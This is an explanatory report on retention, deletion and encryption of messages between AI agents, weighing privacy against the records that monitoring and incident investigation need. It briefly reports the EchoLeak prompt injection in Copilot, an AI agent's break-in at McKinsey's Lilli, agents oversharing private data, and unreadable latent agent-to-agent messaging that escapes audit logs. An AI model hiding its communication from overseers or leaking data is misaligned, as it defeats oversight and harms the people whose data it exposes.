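# Ephemeral Messages Between AI Agents and the Records That Oversight Needs

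## Messages between AI agents and the reasons to record them

AI agents coordinate by sending each other messages. One agent hands another a task, the other answers with a result or a question, and both may leave notes in a memory that the whole group can read. These messages often contain personal data or business secrets, and the software that handles them commonly deletes them after about a month or never stores them. An ephemeral message is one that is deleted after a short time, never stored, or made unreadable by destroying its encryption key. Deletion limits what a thief, an opposing lawyer or a prying employee can find, but it also removes records that a monitor, an accident investigator or a court could use to work out what the agents did and who should answer for it.

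### Agents, harnesses, operators and providers

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and sending messages. The model only turns input into output. The harness is the software around the model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and usually writes the log, a stored sequence of records of what the system did. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, the smallest about 100 lines long and the largest about a million. Besides the working parts, it describes a store of transcripts that several of those parts share and from which a user can resume an interrupted session. So harnesses keep messages because agents need them to continue working, and oversight is a later use of the same files.

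The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agents and answers for what they do. The provider is the company that runs the model and may hold its own copy of the traffic. Which company that is isn't always obvious. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Amazon as the data processor when a customer reaches the Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, and refers the customer to Amazon's documentation on retention. Anthropic still requires a 30-day retention period there for its most capable models, but the data stays in Amazon's environment.

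The example throughout this report is a hypothetical insurer that handles health claims with three agents. The intake agent reads a claim and its attachments, the medical-review agent judges whether the policy covers the treatment, and the payment agent pays the claim. The insurer is the operator and rents its model from a provider. The agents exchange 10,000 messages a day of about 2 KB each, roughly a page of text, and many of them contain diagnoses and treatment dates.

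That comes to 20 MB a day, or about 7.3 GB a year. The programmer Willison (2025) had 379 MB of session logs from a single coding agent on his machine, as much as the insurer's agents write in 19 days. Saving 200 KB of surrounding context with every message would raise the insurer's yearly total to 730 GB, which still fits on one disk. The main reason to delete the messages is therefore their contents, not the cost of storage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may hold the full task, the agents' intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it a valuable target.

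### What agents send each other

Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, describe agents communicating to negotiate, split up a task, allocate its parts and gather the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more detailed list, adapted from an older standard for software agents: inform, request, propose, accept, reject, query, confirm and report failure. At the insurer, the intake agent requests a review, the medical-review agent queries the date of an operation, and the payment agent confirms a transfer.

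Commercial products use fewer message categories. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer guide to a feature that lets one model start and direct others, describes three labels for messages: new task, ordinary message and final answer. Each message also names its sender and recipient. The models can start an agent, message it, give it further work, wait for it, interrupt it, or list existing agents.

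A message can be far shorter than the material it summarizes. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a customer's entire order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to the main agent. Anyone who later reads only the messages cannot check the summary against the order history.

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) ran five kinds of three-agent system on mathematics, question-answering and code problems and collected 41,330 exchanges. In 26 of the 30 combinations of system, subject and model, at least 88% of the responses contained reasoning. References to another agent's answer were common only where the system had agents debate. In nearly every other combination, fewer than 15% of responses contained one. A reader of these exchanges would find plenty of reasoning, but often no statement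 of whose earlier answer an agent relied on. These were benchmark problems, and messages in claims handling may look different. But performance fell significantly when Chun and Ahmed removed the reasoning and checking from the messages, so an operator who reduces messages to bare conclusions to limit what can leak may get more errors.

Agents can also communicate without addressing a specific recipient. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) distinguishes structured messages, which have fixed fields for the task, its inputs and its results, from a shared memory, where one agent leaves a note and another finds it later. The note may remain after the task that produced it has ended.

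### The path of one message

The intake agent might tell the medical-review agent that the claimant had knee surgery on 3 March and is asking for eight sessions of physiotherapy. This message begins as model output on the provider's servers, where the first copies can stay. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses interface, which agents use, separately stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer switches storage off. For up to 24 hours, the processing machine may also hold an encrypted cache of the numbers the model computed while reading the text. Anthropic by default keeps no conversation content from its programming interface, but it requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and may keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years.

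The text then reaches the harness, which typically writes it to a transcript. Anthropic says that its coding agent, Claude Code, saves everything that passes through a tool to the transcript in plain text, including any password a command prints, and that only the computer's file permissions protect it. When one agent starts another, the second gets its own transcript. Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* describes a companion file of a few hundred bytes that identifies the exact call the parent used to start that agent. Someone who kept the transcript but lost this file would have to infer which call started the agent.

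Operators can also keep additional copies. Anthropic lets them mirror transcripts to their own storage, and lists compliance and audit among the common reasons for doing so. Developers often add a tracing service to find bugs, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the mainstream tracing platforms also capture prompts and tool activity.

Next the harness adds the message to the medical-review agent's input and sends that input to the provider in a new request, which can leave another set of copies there. The harness may send the message many times, because a model does not by itself carry a conversation over from one call to the next. In OpenAI's sample code for use with storage switched off, the application adds every output to a running history and sends the whole history with each new request. If the medical-review agent takes twelve steps, the provider receives the line about the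 knee surgery twelve times, unless something shortens the history along the way.

Deleting the main transcript on a schedule can leave other copies of a message's contents. The receiving agent may include the contents in a query to an outside tool, whose owner has separate retention rules, or write the surgery date into a memory file. Claude Code's automatic clean-up deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but it does not delete memory files or the memory dumps that a developer can make for debugging. Anthropic warns that these dumps contain the full conversation. OpenClaw, another harness, archives transcripts that users have reset or deleted, and by default it sets no age limit on the archive.

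Some providers also route messages between agents themselves. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature, the operator's application receives encrypted messages and can read only the names of the sender and recipient. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps readable session transcripts until the customer deletes them.

### Four ways a message can be missing

Suppose an investigator asks for the message about the knee surgery and the insurer cannot produce it. If a timer deleted it, the message once existed on a disk, and the places just described are worth searching, starting with backups and the provider's logs.

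Perhaps nobody stored the message. Claude Code has a setting that stops it from writing transcripts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after it has answered, with exceptions such as legal requirements. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automatic filters that check content for misuse, so a classifier result may exist even if the message was not kept.

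The message may also exist but be unreadable to the operator, because it is encrypted and someone else has the key. The investigator then needs the key holder's cooperation, and cannot read the message if the key no longer exists.

Finally, the agents may never put the message into words. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods by which one model passes its internal numerical state directly to another. Their appeal is speed and detail. Choosing one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it takes up more than 40,000 bits, although size is a poor guide to how much of it is meaningful. Liu observes that ordinary text traffic between agents also serves as an audit log, but people cannot read numerical messages without special tools. An operator could archive the numbers and feed them to the same model again, but that would reproduce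 the message's effect without explaining it. These methods require access to the internals of both models, so the insurer could use them with open-weight models on its own machines but not as an ordinary customer of a closed model.

### Monitoring, reconstruction and responsibility

People want records of agent messages for different purposes, and deletion harms some of these purposes much more than others. Live monitoring means checking messages as they pass, to block one or raise an alarm. For example, the insurer might screen every message to the payment agent and stop any that changes a bank account without a matching form. The screen needs the text only for a moment, so the insurer can delete the message straight afterwards without weakening this check.

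*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's existing safety systems check each of a zero-retention customer's interactions separately, after which OpenAI keeps none of the content. OpenAI acknowledges there that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. For example, twenty small changes to claimants' records might each look harmless. Monitoring without storage therefore works only when a single message is enough to reveal the risk. OpenAI's remedy, Private Safety Processing, checks related interactions together, which requires the content to be stored. It can be stored on the customer's own infrastructure or, in an option still under development at the time of the announcement, on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

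Reconstruction starts from a question that nobody had thought of when the message was sent. In July, the claimant complains that the insurer wrongly refused the physiotherapy in March. If the insurer deletes messages after 30 days, it still has the claim form, the decision and perhaps a note that the monitor raised no alarm. These records show that the insurer refused the claim, but not whether the intake agent passed on a wrong surgery date or the medical-review agent misread a correct one, and the two faults need different fixes.

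To help investigators in such cases, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the components around it, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened, but to determine why the model complied, an investigator would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, and the model's reasoning and outputs. Re-running an incident also requires the complete inputs. Ezell and colleagues weigh retention against cost and privacy, and propose a limited default period that an investigation can extend. They accept that a fuller inquiry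 may be impossible under zero retention.

Holding someone responsible requires both a correct reconstruction of events and evidence that the losing side will accept. The insurer wrote the log and has an interest in what it shows. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logging from audit records. Ordinary logging helps developers find bugs but doesn't guarantee that the log is complete or protected from tampering. Audit records let an outsider establish, possibly years later, what a system did and under whose authority. An audit trail, in this sense, is a log complete and trustworthy enough for an outsider to reconstruct events and assign responsibility. Most operators keep less than this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five properties that such evidence requires and finds that the usual monitoring tools neither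 attribute responsibility nor protect the integrity of the evidence.

Deleted text cannot serve either of these later uses. Other traces may narrow down what a message contained, but they cannot restore its wording. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for a single trail to support both ongoing oversight and retrospective investigation, which is sensible as long as the operator does not decide how long to keep the trail based only on what monitoring requires.

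### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in proposals for hiding messages and for making records of them trustworthy.

Encryption uses a key, a long secret number, to turn readable text into unreadable data. In the simplest form, the same key decrypts the data. Other forms use a pair of keys, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key that is needed to decrypt. Whoever has the decryption key controls who can read the message, wherever the data is stored. Encryption often leaves the message's time, length, sender and recipient visible.

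A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common function SHA-256 turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. If the insurer deletes a message and keeps the hash, it cannot recover the text from the hash, but it can check whether a copy found elsewhere matches the original. Hashes offer less privacy when messages are predictable. If a message can only read "approved" or "refused" next to a known claim number, anyone with the hash can hash both versions and see which one matches.

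A digital signature also relies on a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the value matches exactly that text. *Agent Flight Recorder* cites an Internet-Draft from the standards body IETF for an agent audit format that combines SHA-256 hashes with optional signatures. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the text, but not that the text is true or which agent wrote it. If the insurer's harness holds the keys of all three agents, it can sign as any of them.

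## How messages are made to disappear

An operator can delete messages on a timer, destroy the key that decrypts them, let agents encrypt them with keys that the agents erase after use, or pay a provider to process the text without storing it. Each technique affects only some copies of a message and leaves the others readable.

### Deletion on a timer

The harness stores each message with its time of arrival. A scheduled job, run perhaps once a night, deletes messages older than the retention period. With a 30-day period, the insurer's store would level off at about 300,000 messages, or 600 MB. Copies remain in places the job does not search, such as backups and exported files.

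How long a message is kept depends on which event starts the deletion period as well as on the period's length. Anthropic offers a feature that holds a conversation in memory between requests and deletes it no more than an hour after its last use, so a conversation in frequent use can be held for many hours. In its older Assistants interface, OpenAI removes an item from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it, and keeps it indefinitely if the customer never does. The content of a session and the record that it took place can also be deleted at different times. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes software flaws, deletes the customer's source code within seconds of finishing a scan but keeps the rest of the session record until seven days after the session began.

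Expired data are not always erased immediately. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Google marks the logs that the Gemini API keeps for developers for deletion after 55 days by default, or after 7, 14 or 28 days if the developer prefers. Logs that the developer copies into a dataset have no set retention period. Deleting a file from an ordinary disk usually removes only the reference to it, and the data remain until the computer overwrites them.

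### Key destruction

Here the harness stores messages only in encrypted form. It generates a random key for each claim, encrypts every message about that claim with it, and stores the key separately. When the retention period ends, it deletes the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies on old backups that would be impractical to edit. The encrypted messages remain, along with the details that encryption leaves visible, so someone who finds them could still learn, for example, that the agents exchanged forty messages about one claim in an afternoon.

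The insurer has to decide how many messages each key covers. With a single key for all messages, it could only destroy all of them or none. A separate key for each message would let it delete them one at a time, but would require 10,000 keys, or 320 KB, a day. If the insurer decides claim by claim how long to keep messages, one key per claim is a reasonable compromise.

The method fails if a copy of the key survives. If the nightly backup includes the key store and the insurer keeps backups for 90 days, the messages remain recoverable for up to 90 days after the insurer deletes the key. The method also fails for text that has left the encrypted store. Models ordinarily cannot process encrypted text, so the harness decrypts each message before sending it to the provider, whose copy may be encrypted with different keys. Google Cloud may log prompts that its safety classifiers find suspicious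 and keep them for up to 90 days. It does not encrypt those logs with the customer's keys, so they would remain readable after an insurer destroyed its own key.

### Forward secrecy

If two agents encrypt all their messages with one long-lived key, an eavesdropper can record the encrypted traffic for years, steal the key once, and read all of it. A protocol has forward secrecy if stealing the current keys does not let an attacker decrypt earlier messages.

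A chain of keys provides it. Both agents start with the same secret, C1, and a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. From C1 they derive a message key, M1, which encrypts the first message, and the next link of the chain, C2. They then erase C1 and M1. With one message a day, the chain runs like this:

| Day | Starting key | Derived keys | Erased after use | Key that remains |
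|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | C1 | M1 and C2 | C1 and M1 | C2 |
| Tuesday | C2 | M2 and C3 | C2 and M2 | C3 |
| Wednesday | C3 | M3 and C4 | C3 and M3 | C4 |

A thief who breaks in early on Wednesday finds only C3. To read Tuesday's message, the thief would need M2, which comes from C2, and would have to reverse the function to get C2 from C3. However, the thief can run the chain forwards from C3 and read Wednesday's message and all later ones. The messaging protocol Signal therefore combines the chain with fresh random keys, which the two sides exchange as they reply to each other. Signal calls this combination the double ratchet.

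Lodder (2018), in *A2A Forward Secrecy*, proposed the double ratchet for Hyperledger Indy, an open-source digital identity project. Indy's agents were programs that sent messages on behalf of people and organisations, not AI models. Indy had two ways of encrypting their messages. One had no forward secrecy, and the other still let anyone who stole the receiver's long-term key read old messages.

Much of the proposal deals with exceptions to erasing keys. Messages can arrive out of order, so the receiver has to keep the keys for any that are missing. Lodder suggested keeping them for 72 hours by default, never holding more than 2,000, and not storing them at all in highly sensitive applications. A thief who takes a stored key can open the late message. To resume a conversation after a crash, the agents also need a backup of the chain's current state. But a backup that contains C1 would undo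 the erasure of C1, and Lodder left open whether agents need such backups and how to make them. The Indy community accepted the idea in 2018, but according to a status note on the proposal, nobody had done any work on it, and Messaging Layer Security, an IETF standard with the same property, might replace it.

Forward secrecy protects recorded traffic, but not the decrypted message once the receiver has saved it. Lodder left encrypting saved messages to each agent's own system. The insurer's three agents run inside one harness, where there may be little traffic to intercept. Forward secrecy would help more if a hospital's agent sent medical details to the intake agent over the internet.

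### Processing without storage

The remaining technique is never to write the message to disk. The provider receives a request, holds the text in working memory while the model computes, returns the answer and releases the memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer this as zero data retention, under different conditions. The terms below are as of November 2026.

| Provider | Ordinary retention | How to get zero retention | What the provider may still store |
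|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; Responses data for at least 30 days | Prior approval | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse; data in excluded features, such as stored conversations and hosted agents |
| Anthropic | 30 days for the most capable models; see below for the others | Request to the sales team; the most capable models need express authorisation | Flagged content for up to 2 years; safety classifier results; hosted agents' transcripts until the customer deletes them |
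| Google Cloud | Caches for up to 24 hours; flagged prompts for up to 90 days; conversation data in the Interactions interface | The customer changes several settings and avoids some features | Queries to Google Search for up to 3 days and Google Maps data for 30 days, if the customer uses those tools |

For Anthropic's other models, the developer documentation says that no conversation content is kept by default, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises deletion within 30 days. An operator would be safer assuming 30 days. Anthropic may also keep the classifier scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years, long after the text is deleted.

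What Google Cloud stores depends on the customer's contract and settings. The 90-day logging of flagged prompts applies only to customers on the standard online terms; those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. The Interactions interface stores prompts and responses unless the customer turns storage off in each request. One of the two caches can write data derived from the customer's text to disk, so a customer who wants nothing on disk has to turn that cache off. Google Cloud does not support customer-managed encryption keys for it.

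A zero-retention agreement covers only part of what a customer does. Anthropic lets such a customer use excluded features, but the data are then kept under each feature's own rules, such as 29 days for requests submitted in batches. An agreement with one company also may not carry over to a reseller. A customer with OpenAI's approval for zero retention who uses OpenAI's flagship models through Google Cloud needs a separate approval there. Without it, Google logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days, even if the request includes a setting that turns off storage.

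Providers have also made zero retention harder to get for their strongest models. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Checks on single requests can miss some misuse, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Customers objected to the requirement, particularly in regulated industries, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for eligible companies. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers after written notice.

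Anthropic's permanent replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the customer stores the inputs and outputs in its own cloud account under its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse them there. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. "Zero data retention" here therefore means that the provider retains nothing. The customer still has the messages, and a thief or an opposing lawyer would look for them there.

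Operators face a similar choice in their own monitoring software. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how programs report what they are doing. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for details such as the model used and the number of tokens, but still leave out message content by default. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, notes that the event that can carry the chat history is opt-in, and OpenObserve, which sells monitoring tools, says this is because messages often contain personal data. The default could change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* has the status "Development". Google, by contrast, switches on its developer logs by default for the Interactions interface, and since 26 October 2026 also for the older Generate Content interface in new projects.

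### One message after its timer has expired

If the intake agent sends its message about the knee surgery on 10 March and the harness deletes it from the message store 30 days later, on 9 April, several copies may still remain elsewhere.

One copy of the message is in the receiver's context, the text that the model gets as input at each step. The medical-review agent's session is still open because the agent is waiting for a letter from the hospital, and the harness keeps the session's history in a separate transcript with its own timer. When the letter arrives on 20 April, eleven days after the message was deleted, the harness sends the whole history to the provider again, including the surgery date.

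That request creates a new copy at the provider. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, the copy made on 10 March disappears around the same time as the insurer's copy, but the new copy lasts until 20 May, or longer if a safety classifier flags the request.

The surgery date may also survive in a reworded copy. Harnesses commonly replace the older part of an overlong history with a summary, and the agent may have written "knee surgery 3 March, physiotherapy requested" to its long-term memory. A clean-up job that searches for the original message would miss both. Similarly, deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, according to Rojas (2026) in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete every source that contains it, including files and archived chats, and OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted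 memories for up to 30 days. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, the customer stores the files, so the insurer has to set a retention period for them.

While reviewing the claim in March, the agent also used tools. If it looked up recovery times through Google Search, Google's copy of the query expired within three days. If it consulted an outside medical database, the database owner's rules determine how long that query is kept. The tool's answer, which may repeat the surgery date, is now in the agent's transcript and perhaps in the claim file.

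The insurer's last nightly backup to include the message dates from 8 April and, with 90-day retention, is kept until 7 July. Any tracing service that the insurer has allowed to capture content holds another copy under its own retention rules.

Staff can create a much longer-lived copy of a disappearing message. If an employee pastes the message into Claude Code while checking a claim in it, the session's transcript may be available to the employer through Anthropic's Compliance interface. Anthropic stores the transcripts available there for six years unless the employer has set a shorter period or has zero retention for those sessions.

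If the insurer had encrypted this claim's data in its message store, transcripts, memory files and backups with a single key, destroying that key on 9 April would have made it all unreadable, though the open session would also have lost its history. The copies at the provider, the medical database and the tracing service would have remained. To have those deleted too, the insurer would need to know where the message had gone, so thorough deletion depends on a record of each message's path, though not of its text.

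### What the sender cannot verify

The insurer can at least search its own systems, which an outside sender cannot do. Suppose a hospital's agent supplied the surgery date and now asks the insurer to delete it. The insurer can send a signed confirmation, but the confirmation could still be false.

A receiver can easily prove that it has a message. The hospital could send it a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number combined with the message, which practically nobody could compute without the text. No similar test can prove deletion, because a receiver that had kept the message could simply not answer. An auditor who finds no copy can rule out only the places searched. Putting an expiry date in a signed message does not help either, since the date specifies when the receiver should delete the text but cannot enforce the deletion.

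According to Lodder's list of threats, even with the double ratchet, a contact can keep a user's messages forever and can to some extent prove to a third party who sent them. Deleting on schedule may therefore leave the sender worse informed than the receiver. If the hospital has erased its own copy and kept no hash, it cannot check any version of the message that the insurer later produces.

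## What short retention protects

A thief can copy only the messages that still exist on the day of the break-in. For an operator with steady traffic and a working timer, the number at risk is a simple product:

messages exposed = messages per day × days retained

At the insurer's 10,000 messages a day, a thief who copies the whole store gets 300,000 messages if the retention period is 30 days and 1.83 million if it is 183 days. If a claim takes forty messages, the thief gets the messages for 7,500 claims in the first case and 45,750 in the second.

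The formula assumes one quick theft. An intruder who stays also collects the messages that arrive during the stay, so the length of the stay is added to the retention period. After 60 days, the intruder has 900,000 messages under the shorter period and 2.43 million under the longer one. The longer period then makes the loss 2.7 times as large, compared with 6.1 times for a quick theft. Even an insurer that stored nothing would lose 600,000 messages over those 60 days if the intruder could read live traffic.

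Some messages contain only information that the thief could find elsewhere. The insurer's claim file, for example, also has the diagnosis and the surgery date. If the thief can reach that file, deleting the messages protects only what the file lacks, such as an agent's guess that the claimant is exaggerating, a relative's illness mentioned in passing, or a password. Short retention helps most when the message store is easier to break into than the claim files, as a developer's log folder may well be.

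### Exposures in 2026

On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by the security start-up CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent found 22 entry points that required no login, one of which copied part of its input straight into database commands. Within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database, including 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. It also found 217,000 agent messages that had passed through outside AI services. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

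McKinsey (2026) replied that it had fixed the flaw within hours, and that its investigation had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data without authorisation. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their scope. Its figures are best read as what an intruder could have reached.

Lilli launched in 2023, so the 46.5 million messages had built up over 26 to 38 months, at an average of 1.2 to 1.8 million a month. A 30-day retention period would have left about one month's messages in the database, or more if use was growing, and with modest growth it would have cut the total by well over 90%. It would not have protected the 728,000 files in the same system or the instructions that control how Lilli answers, which an intruder could have rewritten.

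A 30-day timer would not have protected the private messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because the site was only three days old when its database was found exposed. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. The cloud security firm Wiz found that a key in the site's public code opened the entire database, because nobody had set the rules that limit which records a visitor can read. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 4,060 private conversations between agents without encryption or access controls. Some contained plain-text credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to a paid service. Wiz could also read 1.5 million of the tokens that agents used to log in to Moltbook, and 35,000 email addresses.

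Moltbook's team blocked access to the messages about two and a half hours after Wiz first contacted the team. A 30-day deletion timer would not have protected any messages, because none on the site were that old, but an ordinary access rule would have protected them all.

Timers that delete messages also fail to cover much of the data that agents and AI services leave behind. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found an open storage container belonging to the AI service 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, of which more than 144,000, or less than 1%, were AI chat logs containing personal information, and that nobody had confirmed malicious access. A month earlier, Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reported that AI agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code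 repositories, some showing customer records and unreleased features. Deleting the agents' messages would not have removed the screenshots.

### Agents pass on more than the task needs

Agents can tell each other more than they have to, which strengthens the case for deleting their messages. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation but included the patient's complete medical record in its message to a second agent.

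To measure how common this is, the study used 1,000 scenarios, each with a set of sensitive fields and a list of the fields the task required. It counted a leak whenever a sensitive field that was not on the list appeared, whether or not an outsider saw the data. Messages between agents contained a leak in 68.8% of cases, shared memory in 46.7% and final outputs in 27.2%. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The ordering may have held up better, since messages leaked at least as often as final outputs with all five models.

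In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents hold 4,410 different conversations, such as one between a patient's agent and a psychiatrist's. They judged each disclosure by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor, but not a loan officer, to see a diagnosis.

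In six-turn conversations, the leakiest model revealed about 4.7% of the details it should have withheld, and the most discreet about 0.8%. The most discreet model also shared only 24.5% of what the task required, compared with 45.6% for the leakiest, and no model was both helpful and discreet. Leakage rose by up to three times between one turn and six. These rates are far lower than those in *AgentLeak*, partly because Sharma and colleagues counted individual details, while *AgentLeak* recorded a leak if even one field was exposed. All seven models were open-weight and fairly small, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

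Both groups could measure needless sharing only because they had kept the messages. An insurer that deletes its agents' messages within minutes can detect needless sharing only by monitoring them in real time.

Permission systems do little about this kind of sharing. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentCrypt* that much of the risk arises after an agent has legitimately obtained data, when it passes the data to another agent, puts them in a tool call or saves them. They cite a finding that GPT-4 leaked private information in over 25% of simulated cases. This comes from a 2024 benchmark of a model released in 2023, so it is better evidence of how the concern began than of how today's models perform. Their main argument does not depend on that figure, because they want a guarantee that holds however badly the model behaves.

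*AgentCrypt* has three levels. At the first, agents exchange plain text. At the second, each database cell has a rule about who may read it, and the tool that fetches a cell encrypts it for those readers before the agent receives it. If an agent fetches a manager's salary by mistake and passes it on, an unauthorized recipient cannot decrypt it.

At the third level, the agent may compute with private data, and a separate program, the wrapper, tracks everything the agent has read. The wrapper encrypts the answer so that only someone entitled to read all of the inputs can open it. This prevents people from learning private data through some indirect questions. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. From the figure she got back, she could work out whether Charlie earns more than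 100,000. Since the answer depends on Charlie's salary, the wrapper makes it unreadable to her.

In tests of the third level, the agents picked the right data and tool in at least 85% of scenarios, and no private data leaked in the rest. The design prevents such leaks if the data is labelled correctly, and Karthikeyan and colleagues name this labelling as the main limitation. Labelling would be hard for the insurer because the surgery date arrives in a hospital's letter, where no cell has a rule attached. The medical-review agent also has to read the date to judge the claim, so an ordinary transcript of its input would still contain the date in plain text. This kind of encryption can reduce how much a stolen log reveals, but the insurer must still guard or delete the readable text.

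### People who never agreed to a record

The claimant gave the insurer a surgery date to get physiotherapy paid for. The surgeon named in the letter and the sister who drove the claimant home gave the insurer no information themselves, and none of them agreed to a permanent archive of what three AI agents wrote about them. *I TRUST YOU BUT YOUR AI AGENT IS A SNITCH*, an essay on agents in private chats, argues that agents that leak private information should be kept out unless everyone in the chat agrees. An insurer could hardly ask everyone mentioned in a medical letter for consent. Deleting the messages once the claim is settled is closer to what those people would expect, and contextual integrity supports it because they or their doctors shared the information for one purpose.

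However, the claimant may need the same record. By the time of the July complaint about the refused physiotherapy, a 30-day timer has already deleted the message that could prove the error. The insurer can say that the deletion protected the claimant's privacy, but it also removed evidence against the insurer.

So an operator cannot assume that the people mentioned in its messages want those messages deleted. The insurer could keep the messages about a refused claim until the appeal deadline has passed, or give the claimant a copy before deleting them. It could remove the sister's details at once, because they have no bearing on the appeal. Data-protection law sets some of these limits, but the conflict would exist without it.

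### Passwords and trade secrets

Agents handle credentials in their work, and some of these end up in logs. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's settings and exposed live passwords. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files in this way across ten sessions. An operator that stored all ten transcripts would have to clean up each one.

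Deleting a transcript is a poor remedy for a leaked password, because a thief may already have used the password. The operator has to replace it, and the copy in the old transcript is then harmless. Filters that remove passwords before the harness writes the log are better still, and they work reasonably well on keys with a recognisable format.

Trade secrets and diagnoses are harder to protect. The insurer cannot replace a claimant's medical history, and no fixed format distinguishes a secret pricing rule from an ordinary sentence. Masking can also miss copies. The security company Miggo notes that LangSmith, a widely used tracing service, lets customers mask particular inputs and outputs, but that the traces often keep raw details that developers need for debugging. A short retention period has a clear advantage over redaction for information that stays sensitive for years and that filters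 cannot reliably find.

### Surveillance of staff and later uses

An archive of agent messages also records what employees asked the agents to do. At McKinsey, CodeWall's agent combined two flaws to read individual employees' search histories, which revealed what they were working on. A manager with access to the database could have read the same histories without using the flaws. The insurer's managers could count how often each claims handler overrules the medical-review agent and use the counts to decide whom to dismiss, although nobody had planned this when the logging began.

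Companies also keep conversations because they might be useful later. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the mistake behind another leak as familiar and "amplified by the practice of logging every interaction for training or quality purposes".

The insurer could instead keep the messages, restrict who may read them and for what purpose, and record every access. These rules protect staff from a curious colleague, but less well from the company itself, which can change them. A new owner may see the archive as training data, and a court may order the company to preserve it. If the messages have already been deleted, future managers cannot use them. However, an employee whom the insurer blames for a wrong payment may want the messages that show what the agent recommended.

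### One archive as a target

If all the agents write to one store, an attacker needs to break into only that store. Miggo says LangSmith processes nearly a billion events a day for many companies. eSecurity Planet's *Hack the AI Brain* reports that Miggo found a flaw in LangSmith that could have let an attacker take over the account of any logged-in user who visited a malicious web page. The attacker would have gained the account's trace history as well as its current traffic.

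Better security might reduce this risk as much as deletion would. Suppose the insurer keeps messages for 183 days and has a 6% chance of a breach in a given year. Its expected loss is 6% of the 1.83 million stored messages, or about 110,000 a year. Cutting retention to 30 days reduces the expected loss to 18,000. Keeping messages for 183 days but lowering the chance of a breach to 1% reduces it to 18,300 and preserves five more months of evidence.

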